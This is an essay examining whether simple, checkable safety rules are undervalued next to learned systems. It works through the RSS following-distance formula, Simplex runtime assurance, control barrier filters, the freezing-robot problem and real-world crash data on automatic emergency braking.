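# Simple Safety Rules and Learned Performance: Are Cheap Guarantees Undervalued?

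## What the claim says and what would test it

A simple safety rule is a mechanism that a person can state in a few lines and check by reading. For example, a car must stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time if that car brakes hard. Engineers use such rules in cars, aircraft, robots and software, usually to prevent one sort of harm, though the rules often make the system slower or less convenient. A recurring claim is that researchers undervalue these rules and prefer learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than handwritten rules. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, think their field does this too.

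Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gave a formula for the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front. It uses the speeds of the two cars, the response time of the rear car and assumptions about acceleration and braking. The rear car must brake whenever the gap falls below this minimum. They proved that a car obeying the rule never runs into the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than the formula assumes and does not reverse.

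A planner trained on human driving contains no such distance. The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed, and in an end-to-end system it is trained together with the other parts. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), which describes a newer system that learns from simulated traffic, reports that most end-to-end systems learn by imitating logs of human drivers. An imitating planner slows down behind a stopped car because the drivers in its logs did. This is usually enough, but *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes a case where it was not. In a photorealistic simulator, the end-to-end model UniAD approached a car standing 20 metres ahead, kept driving and hit it after four seconds, even though it had detected the car. A hand-written planner using the same detections steered around it.

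That scene was picked as an illustration, but the pattern extends beyond it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyzed the collisions of end-to-end planners and found that in the large majority, the system had detected the threat but failed to respond. A distance rule addresses this failure. In the scene above, though, it would have stopped the vehicle behind the standing car, perhaps for a long time, rather than steering around it.

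Look also states the current form of the neglect claim, which is that researchers widely treat hand-written planners as outdated and seldom use them as baselines, the simple methods run beside a new one to show how much it adds. The simplest baselines in NAVSIM, a well-known driving benchmark, are a car that holds its speed and a small neural network whose only input is the car's own motion.

### Simple, provable and conservative

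The following-distance rule is simple, provable and cautious, but other safety rules often have only some of these properties. People who defend safety rules tend to praise all three as if they went together.

A guarantee is a proof that a stated kind of harm cannot happen, or stays below some bound, as long as listed assumptions hold. It needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as safe. For the following-distance rule, the specification is that the rear car does not hit the front car from behind. No rule could guarantee that the car never has an accident, because a car boxed in by motorway traffic cannot stop other cars from steering into it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the general point about software that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the word "guarantee" more loosely.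 Its definition also includes an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, if the estimate converges as the computer does more work. Such an estimate may be very useful, but it is weaker than a proof.

A clean test record is weaker too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that a car that causes one accident every N hours on average still has at least a 13% chance of completing N hours of testing without one. For rare accidents, the chance is closer to 37%. Showing by driving alone that a car causes less than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would restart the count. The record also applies only while conditions stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

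A rule is conservative if it accepts lost performance or false alarms to avoid harm. How conservative the following-distance rule is depends on one number, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front. For example, two cars are travelling at 90 km/h. The rear car needs half a second to respond, may speed up by 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 58 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, the formula requires 97 metres. The rule and the proof are the same in both cases. The proof holds in more situations under the second assumption, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally.

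Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when it predicts a forward collision. Its purpose is simple, but the case for it rests on crash statistics rather than a formal proof. AEB must first recognise a vehicle or a pedestrian, and the software that does this may be learned. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, counts AEB among AI-powered driver assistance features.

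Linear probes are simpler still. A probe is a classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a probe as needing a few hundred labelled examples to train and one matrix multiplication per input to run. Although anyone can write down what a probe computes, nobody can say in advance which requests it will get wrong. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long texts and conversations of several turns.

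The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is the opposite case. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, counts 8,700 lines of C code, 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and about 25 person-years of work, including design and implementation. The guarantee holds under the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs are still being extended to more processors. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, finished the proof for another processor family that the kernel keeps one application's secrets from leaking to another. AI has now made large proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026)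 puts the total at 180 million lines, 900 times the figure for seL4. A computer can check these proofs, but they are too long for anyone to read, so making proofs easier to produce does not make them simple.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer in the company's driverless taxis that checks every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks paths that break them. The limits may be simple, but the layer that applies them is also AI-based.

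| Mechanism | Simple? | Guarantee? | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following-distance rule | Yes | Yes, if the front car brakes no harder than assumed | Depends on the braking assumed |
| Automatic emergency braking | In purpose; its perception may be learned | No | Depends on how early it brakes |
| Linear probe for harmful requests | Yes | No | Depends on the alarm threshold |
| seL4 microkernel | No | Yes, under listed assumptions | No; it refuses only what the specification forbids |
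| Waymo's validation layer | No | Waymo describes none | Yes; it can veto the driver |
| UniAD's learned planner | No | No | No |

We therefore can't use a good crash record for AEB to argue for formal proof, or the success of seL4 to argue for keeping things simple.

### The share of achievable safety

To judge whether a rule does much or little, one has to compare it with the best alternative. Let H₀ be the harm with no safety system, H_rule the harm with the rule and H_best the harm with the best known system. The share of achievable safety is the harm the rule removes, divided by the harm the best system removes:

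$$\text{share} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{rule}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{best}}}$$

In a hypothetical city with 100 injuries a year, the rule would reduce injuries to 51 and the best system known would reduce them to 15. The rule would prevent 49 injuries and the best system 85, so the rule provides 49/85, or 58%, of the largest reduction anyone knows how to achieve.

The statistician David Hand used the same ratio to compare classification methods in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). For each of ten randomly chosen data sets, he recorded three error rates: the rate from always guessing the most common class, the rate from linear discriminant analysis, which is one of the oldest methods, and the lowest rate he could find in the literature. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing. Alignment researchers use a similar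 measure. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones and reported the "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines this as the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor, divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels.

A high share of the improvement can hide a large difference in what remains. On one of Hand's data sets, the old method achieved 91% of the improvement but made nearly six times as many errors as the best one (8.3% against 1.4%). In the invented city, 51 injuries are more than three times 15. Hand and another statistician, Jerome Friedman, disagreed over this point, though neither misread the numbers. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand wrote that he saw a large first improvement where Friedman saw a large cut in the proportion remaining. Friedman maintained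 in his *Comment* that the newer methods had substantially advanced the field. Hand could add that small differences in error often vanish when real conditions differ from the test. But with deaths and injuries, people care about how many remain, so that number ought to appear alongside the share.

Both reductions must also come from the same setting. Suppose the 15 injuries came from another town, where the best system had cut injuries from 40 to 15, or by 62.5%. The same percentage cut in the first city would leave 37.5 injuries, and the rule's share would be 78%, not 58%. Mistakes of this size are easy to make with published figures. UniAD's score in the simulator that Look used ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 out of 100, depending on the simulator version and the set of scenarios. That 8.8-point spread is almost as large as the 9.7 points by which the best hand-written planner beat UniAD when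 both ran under the same conditions.

The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of two planners. On recorded drives, one hand-written planner collided less often than UniAD's under a strict collision test (0.14% versus 0.53%) but more often under a coarse one (0.75% versus 0.28%). The traffic in recorded drives also does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) cautions that a strong score on recordings does not necessarily carry over to such tests.

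The rule's share also depends on when it is measured. If a better system brought the city's injuries down to 5, the share would fall to 52%, even though the rule would still prevent 49 injuries.

### Three meanings of "undervalued"

People who call safety rules undervalued may mean any of three things. The effectiveness claim is that the rules deliver much of the achievable safety at low cost. The adoption claim is that companies adopted them late or users switched them off. The credit claim is that the people who devised them got less credit than the results warranted. The adoption and credit claims can be true separately, since a rule could be in every car while nobody remembers who devised it, or could win prizes and never be used outside the laboratory.

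**Effectiveness.** Evidence that simple rules provide only a small share of the achievable safety, measured in one setting, would count against this claim. So would evidence that they leave a large amount of serious harm or make the system much less useful. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that safe gaps on an icy hill and on dry, flat road differ so much that few people would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance. Look's results show a similar tradeoff. All sixteen hand-written planners in the study collided less often per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the two best also completed more of the route. The other fourteen drove more slowly and got less far, so part of their safety came from driving less.

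The evidence on adoption is dates, installation rates and records of who disabled which systems. Prompt adoption would count against the claim. So would a delay with a good reason, such as sensors that were still too expensive or early versions that braked for shadows, because engineers who wait for such reasons have weighed the rule. Some evidence from new cars already counts against the claim. Waymo has its validation layer, and the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs a learned end-to-end driver with what Kani calls a "parallel classical safety stack". Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. They show that hand-written limits and classical methods still have a place beside learned driving, but not how much harm these safeguards prevent.

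The claim about **credit** is the hardest of the three to test, and most of what people have written about it in alignment is opinion. *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* argues that researchers in the field often overcomplicate, and its list of successes includes several that rest on linear probes. None of the successes is a guarantee, so the list supports simple methods in general, not safety rules in particular. *Against Deep Ideas* argues that a project that seems profound will draw more interest than an equally promising one that seems boring, and that this bias is "fairly strong" among alignment researchers. One of its examples of an overrated direction is Heuristic Arguments, a programme that looks for formal, proof-like explanations of what neural networks do. If the example is right, work towards guarantees may get too much attention rather than too little.

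*The Field of AI Alignment* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It describes two hypothetical new researchers. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she can't make progress on the problem, and leaves for governance work. Bob studies debate between AI systems, produces toy results and stays. On this account, the field selects for people with tangible results, which should favour simple methods.

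Neither post includes a count. A proper test would pair simple and sophisticated work with similar measured results, then compare reviewers' scores, citations, funding and jobs. If the simple work did as well or better on these measures, the claim that it gets too little credit would fail. Few citations alone would not establish the claim, because a rule that prevents little harm may deserve little credit. The pairing therefore has to start from figures on effectiveness.

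## What the proofs establish and what they assume

A proof can establish part of the effectiveness claim without crash statistics, but only where its assumptions hold. This is true of the following-distance rule and of two designs that constrain an untrusted controller, the Simplex architecture and safety filters.

### The following-distance rule

The rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in mathematical form. The rest of RSS covers cars alongside, right of way, and places the car cannot see, such as the space behind a parked van.

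To find the smallest safe gap, imagine that both cars do the worst that the assumptions allow. The leader, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking assumed, and stops after w²/2B metres. The follower, travelling at speed v, needs a response time t before it brakes, and during that time it speeds up at a rate a. It covers vt + ½at² metres and reaches a speed of v + at. It then brakes at b, the gentlest braking it may use, and takes another (v + at)²/2b metres to stop. The gap has to make up the difference:

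$$d_{\min} = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2B}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The follower takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². If the follower then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², the required gap is 25 + 1.5 + 98 − 39.1, or about 85 metres. If it brakes at no less than 8 m/s², the third term halves and the gap falls to about 36 metres. The two-second rule that many learner drivers memorise gives 50 metres at this speed. The formula gives the same distance if the follower brakes at no less than about 6.3 m/s².

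The rule can therefore be more or less cautious than ordinary advice, depending on the follower's brakes. More caution means fewer cars per lane. If cars are five metres long, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour with 85-metre gaps and about 2,200 with 36-metre gaps.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. To do this, it assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

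This assumption is easy to break by accident. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², with everything else as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, yet the follower would gain almost 10 metres on the leader before their speeds matched. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher value of b for robotic cars, which can brake better than a typical human driver. That works as long as b does not exceed B.

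RSS also uses the gap to define who causes a crash. Once the gap is too small, the follower must brake as described above, and the leader must not brake harder than B. Two cars that both comply cannot collide, so after any rear-end collision at least one broke the rules and is responsible under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that the limits describe reasonable behaviour and need not be physical limits. A leader might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and a follower that kept exactly the 85 metres and otherwise did the worst the rules allow would then hit it at about 28 km/h. The leader would be at fault under RSS and the theorem would still be true, but people might be hurt. The guarantee is that a car that obeys RSS never causes an accident, as RSS defines "cause".

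*Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, from Mobileye, the company that developed RSS, examines whether that definition matches ordinary judgement. It applies the rules to 37 situations that precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in US data, and compares the blame that RSS assigns with the blame that a person would assign. This is a useful check on the specification, but it does not measure how many crashes the rules would prevent.

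### The Simplex architecture

RSS only helps if the planner obeys it, and nobody can confirm that a large neural network will by reading it. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), avoids this problem. A complex controller runs the machine, but only within an envelope that a simple, reliable controller can handle.

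Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program runs first, but it may only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that even a person could take the fast program's place.

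Moving machines are harder because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct, so the monitor instead checks where the command would lead. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a ground rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. The rover's state is called recoverable if the rover could still stop before the nearest obstacle.

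Suppose the rover moves at 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 metres to stop. The monitor checks the learned controller's command ten times a second. An obstacle is 4.5 metres ahead, and the controller issues a command to hold speed. At the next check the rover will be 4.1 metres away, still far enough to stop, so the monitor allows the command. The controller then issues the same command again, which would bring the rover to 3.7 metres, too close to stop. The monitor blocks this command, the fallback brakes, and the rover stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle.

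The proof starts with the rover in a recoverable state. At each check, the rover follows the learned controller's command only if the monitor has confirmed that it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise the fallback brakes, and a separate proof shows that braking keeps the rover in a recoverable state. The rover therefore never leaves the recoverable states and never hits the obstacle. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers need to prove only that the fallback and the switching rule are correct. The commands could come from a neural network, a human or a random number generator.

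Engineers call this family of designs runtime assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that the proof gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they update the controller. Systems already in use include Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground.

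In practice, the trusted part includes more than the fallback and the switching rule. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the trusted software, and that the fallback always runs on time. He trusts some components without a formal proof. His main example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one built on control laws from the 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha trusts the 747 control laws because they had been in use for more than 25 years.

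Proving the fallback safe is hard for many machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. Its monitor always keeps a complete backup plan that it has already checked, such as "steer to the side of the road and stop". At each step, an unverified planner proposes a new plan that begins with the learned controller's next command. The monitor simulates the new plan and adopts it only if the machine would stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the machine follows the stored plan. Only the monitor has to be correct. In one simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew unsupervised, but with the monitor, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

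A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy this safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. If the learned controller never gives a command that rules out recovery, and the planner and the monitor are both as good as possible, the learned controller keeps control at every step. This theorem requires much stronger assumptions about the components than the safety theorem does, so a real system may have the safety guarantee and still interrupt the learned controller more often than it needs to.

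The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback kept control permanently. Phan and colleagues' design returns control once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation shows that no new switch is near. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) adds a minimum waiting time for a parcel robot that drives on a pavement.

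### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor intervenes abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car whose monitor can intervene only by braking at full strength, which passengers would dislike. A safety filter instead changes the learned controller's command as little as it can.

The filter needs a number, h, that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The states where h is zero or more form the safe set. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit the wall, but no brake could stop it in time, so its state is outside the safe set.

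For a car heading straight at a wall, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the hardest possible braking. A suitable choice is h = d − v²/2b, the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The filter then enforces the condition

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The spare distance may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly the less of it there is. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays there. If some available command can always meet the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

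For the car and the wall, the condition limits the car's acceleration to b(γh/v − 1), where a negative number means braking. The limits below are for a speed of 10 m/s, braking of up to 4 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 37.5 m | +3.5 m/s² |
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

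Inside the safe set, the limit never requires more than 4 m/s² of braking, so the brakes can always meet it. At every moment, the filter applies the permitted acceleration closest to the learned controller's output. It starts to slow the car 32.5 metres from the wall, whereas a Simplex monitor would not intervene until about 12.5 metres and would then brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a problem of this kind and found the filters slightly more conservative.

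Here h fits on one line, but for a more complex machine, finding a large safe set is the hardest part of the work. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the usual methods scale badly and may find sets far smaller than the largest possible one. The machine then avoids many harmless states. A filter can thus be simple to run and check at each moment, even though most people could not check the calculation behind its safe set by hand.

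Shields apply the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. If the system has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. It first crosses out the harmful states. It then crosses out every state in which each available action could lead to a crossed-out state, and repeats this step until there are no more to cross out. The remaining states are the safe set, and the shield replaces any action that could lead out of it with one that could not.

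A controller trained behind a shield may come to rely on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing task, for a million steps. In one version, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller received a penalty for the unrecoverable action and the run ended safely. In tests from 1,000 random starting points, the controllers trained with replacements produced an unrecoverable action in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. The result comes from one small task, but it suggests that engineers who train a system behind a shield should not expect to remove the shield later.

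### Sensors, friction and slopes

These proofs are all about a model of the machine and its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the system. For a car, this would include the position and speed of everything it could hit. If the cameras miss the car ahead, the RSS formula can't be used to check the gap to it.

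Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat planning and sensing separately, and their theorem covers only planning. They argue that sensing errors depend little on how the car drives, so engineers can measure them on recorded data. Testing sensing directly would still require more than a billion hours of recordings, so they propose combining several sensing systems, which would reduce the requirement to about 100,000 hours. A reduction that large depends on the systems rarely failing at the same time, but fog or low sun could affect more than one of them. Even with a strict proof about planning, the safety result for the whole car is a probability.

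Friction and slopes change the braking rates in the formula, so a gap can be too short even when the sensors work perfectly. On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking of both cars in the earlier example by about 0.6 m/s², and the gap they need rises from 85 to 99 metres. If a wet road reduces both cars' braking by a quarter, the required gap rises to 105 metres. A follower that kept only 85 metres could hit the leader at about 35 km/h on the slope and 39 km/h on the wet road.

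Those crashes happen only if the follower speeds up for a full second before it brakes. A follower that holds its speed during that second needs 74 metres on the slope and 77 on the wet road, so 85 metres is enough. A practical benefit of conservative rules is that caution in one assumption can make up for an error in another, although the proof does not guarantee this.

RSS lets the parameters vary with road conditions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention wet surfaces, ice and snow. But the car must then sense correctly how slippery the road is.

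Someone also has to choose the values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave this to regulation, and Mobileye wants the industry, standards bodies and regulators to settle them together. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on the assumptions behind safety models for automated driving, is part of this effort. Such standards can make companies state what they assume about other road users, which makes it harder for a company to shorten its following distances by quietly assuming that nobody brakes hard. The standard cannot ensure that other drivers behave as assumed. In aviation, there is a standard for the architecture itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe an ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, which at first covered Simplex designs and later allowed for filters.

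Engineers can also build the error into the proof by assuming that disturbances stay within some range and proving safety for every disturbance in that range. If the distance to the wall in the earlier example could be wrong by up to 2 metres, they would subtract 2 metres from h. Each allowance makes the safe set smaller and the machine more cautious. An error larger than the allowance still voids the guarantee, and no reasonable allowance covers an obstacle that the sensors missed.

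Recent work tries to make the assumptions explicit while the machine is running. Jäger and colleagues require the monitor to switch to the fallback before the robot leaves the limits within which the fallback's own guarantee holds. They calculate those limits from a model of the robot's position, heading and speed, which would not cover a wheel slipping on ice. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want each sensing component to come with a written contract. For every pedestrian it detects, the component would report how uncertain the detection is and under what conditions it is reliable. When those conditions fail, it would report "unknown", and a Simplex-style layer could switch to the safe controller. This is a research agenda and has not yet been shown to work in practice. It also leaves open how a component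 could reliably detect that its own conditions have failed, a difficulty that proposals for guarantees on general AI systems share.

### The freezing robot problem

As engineers add margins for more possible errors, a robot may have no move that counts as safe. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this happens in crowds and calls it the "freezing robot" problem. A typical planner predicts each pedestrian's path separately. These predictions become less certain further into the future, until the areas where people might be cover every route. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists.

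*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better prediction alone is not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would still block its way. Pedestrians would often make room, but a planner that predicts each person in isolation cannot take this into account. Excessive caution can also be unsafe. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

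Trautman's own solution was to model how people and robots make room for each other. He tested it in a university dining hall at peak hours, in a study of 488 runs. At densities close to one person per square metre, his best method did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

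These good results come from real crowds, but the method gives up the worst-case assumption that made a guarantee possible. It relies on people making room, which someone looking at a phone may not do. Here the more sophisticated method was both safer and more useful than the cautious one, which counts against the idea that caution and safety always go together. Adoption was also slow, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* still reported in 2018 that most earlier navigation algorithms did not model joint collision avoidance.

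*Frozone* (2020) does not assume that people will cooperate. The robot tracks the pedestrians around it, works out which of them could trap it, and steers away in advance from the area where that could happen. *Frozone* aims to make freezing rarer in crowds of up to one person per square metre, but does not claim to rule it out.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car that avoided every situation other drivers could make dangerous would have to stay in the parking lot. RSS therefore assumes that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. This lets the car drive in traffic without freezing, but the guarantee does not cover drivers who exceed those limits, such as the lead driver who brakes at 10 m/s².

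A robot that never moves satisfies a specification that only prohibits collisions. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied a related gap between driving safely and completing a mission. In a simulator, they gave cars faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route that used too much fuel. They ran 108 drives with each method. Without a monitor, the cars completed 44% of their missions. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of the faulty missions, and the completion rate stayed at 44%. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, the rate rose to 73%.

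Tsai and Hariri chose faults that a collision monitor cannot detect, so the comparison is not evidence against using Simplex to prevent collisions. It does show that a broader guarantee would depend on more inputs being correct. Their monitor needs the checkpoints, the restricted areas and the remaining fuel, and if someone enters any of these wrongly, it will enforce the wrong mission.

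## Safety records of cars, aircraft and robots

Crash records reflect failures that the proofs for RSS and Simplex do not cover, such as a camera that misses the car ahead or a driver who switches the system off. But it is hard to isolate a safety system's effect in these records, because cars with the system usually differ from cars without it in other ways, such as their age and who buys them.

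### Automatic emergency braking

The most comprehensive study of automatic emergency braking (AEB) on real roads is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The study covers 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers and 21.2 million crashes that police in 16 states recorded between 2016 and 2023. Cars with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%). The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for model years 2021 to 2023.

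PARTS did not know how far most of these vehicles had driven, so it could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it estimated how much a group of cars was on the road from the number of times other drivers hit those cars from behind. This method, quasi-induced exposure, assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car gets hit from behind.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Got hit from behind | Ratio |
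|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, which would mean a reduction of 58%. The published figure is nine points lower because PARTS adjusted for other differences between the two groups, including the driver's age and gender, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type and model year. From model year 2020 on, few cars lacked AEB, so PARTS could not easily separate the effect of AEB from the effect of being a newer car. It assumed that the trend from model years 2015 to 2019 had continued, and subtracted it. The 52% for the newest cars depends on that assumption.

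The adjustment can only use information in police reports and factory records. Suppose cautious drivers are more likely to buy cars with AEB and also leave longer gaps. They would seldom hit the car ahead, but other drivers would still run into them. In the comparison, their caution would then look like an effect of AEB. PARTS acknowledges that age, gender and vehicle model may not fully capture how people drive.

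Another limitation is that PARTS knew whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash. Owners can turn AEB off, and Uber had disabled it during automated driving on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The 49% therefore measures the effect of having AEB in the car, which is probably smaller than the effect of AEB that is running. It also includes the effect of forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to brake. Every car with AEB in the study had this warning too, and the data do not show how many crashes it prevented by itself.

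PARTS later tested its crash-ratio method against odometer readings from 8.6 million small SUVs and pickup trucks. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), vehicles with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often per mile. The crash-ratio method gave 48% for the same vehicles. This agreement suggests that differences in miles driven did not distort the earlier method's results much. It does not rule out an effect from cautious drivers, because the mileage data contained nothing about who was driving.

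The odometer readings also suggest that other drivers hit cars with AEB from behind 6% less often per mile than cars without it (interval 1% to 10%), although a second version of the analysis was consistent with no difference. A common worry is that AEB will brake for a shadow and surprise the driver behind, but if this happened often, these cars should get hit more. If the 6% is real, the crash-ratio method slightly understates the benefit of AEB, and the 49% reduction would become about 52%.

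Carmakers sell AEB, so they have an interest in results that favour it. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US transport department pays for the partnership, the carmakers and NHTSA make decisions by consensus, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation does the analysis. Consensus gives every carmaker in the partnership a veto, but PARTS has still published weak results. Lane departure warnings by themselves had no statistically significant effect on crashes in which a single car left the road. AEB that also detects pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9%.

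The interval around that 9% runs from 3% to 14%. Before adjustment, the reduction appears to be about 26%, so differences between the cars and their drivers account for about two thirds of the apparent benefit. A confounder that PARTS missed could change the 9% estimate a lot, but it would have to be very large to account for a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes.

A count of crashes could still understate the benefit of AEB, since a car that slows down before it hits someone may injure them instead of killing them. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) examined this with the same data, comparing crashes of each severity with one set of control crashes. A crash that AEB made milder therefore counts as a reduction in the more serious category.

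| Severity of crash | Front-to-rear crashes with AEB | Crashes with non-motorists, pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% fewer | 8.5% fewer (any reported injury) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% fewer | 7.9% fewer |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% fewer | 10.0% fewer |

In rear-end crashes, AEB was better at preventing moderate injuries than serious injuries and deaths. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds and impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. AEB prevents few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, and the three figures for these crashes are too close together, and their intervals too wide, to show that it makes the remaining crashes milder.

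AEB was also less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and in full-size pickup trucks, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a bus. Most of these conditions make it harder to recognise an obstacle or to stop in time. Vehicle models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also did worse on the road. The instruction to brake before an impact is the same in all these cases, which suggests that much of the remaining harm depends on sensors, brakes and the software that interprets the scene. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a newer study, examines driving conditions further but does not re-estimate overall effectiveness.

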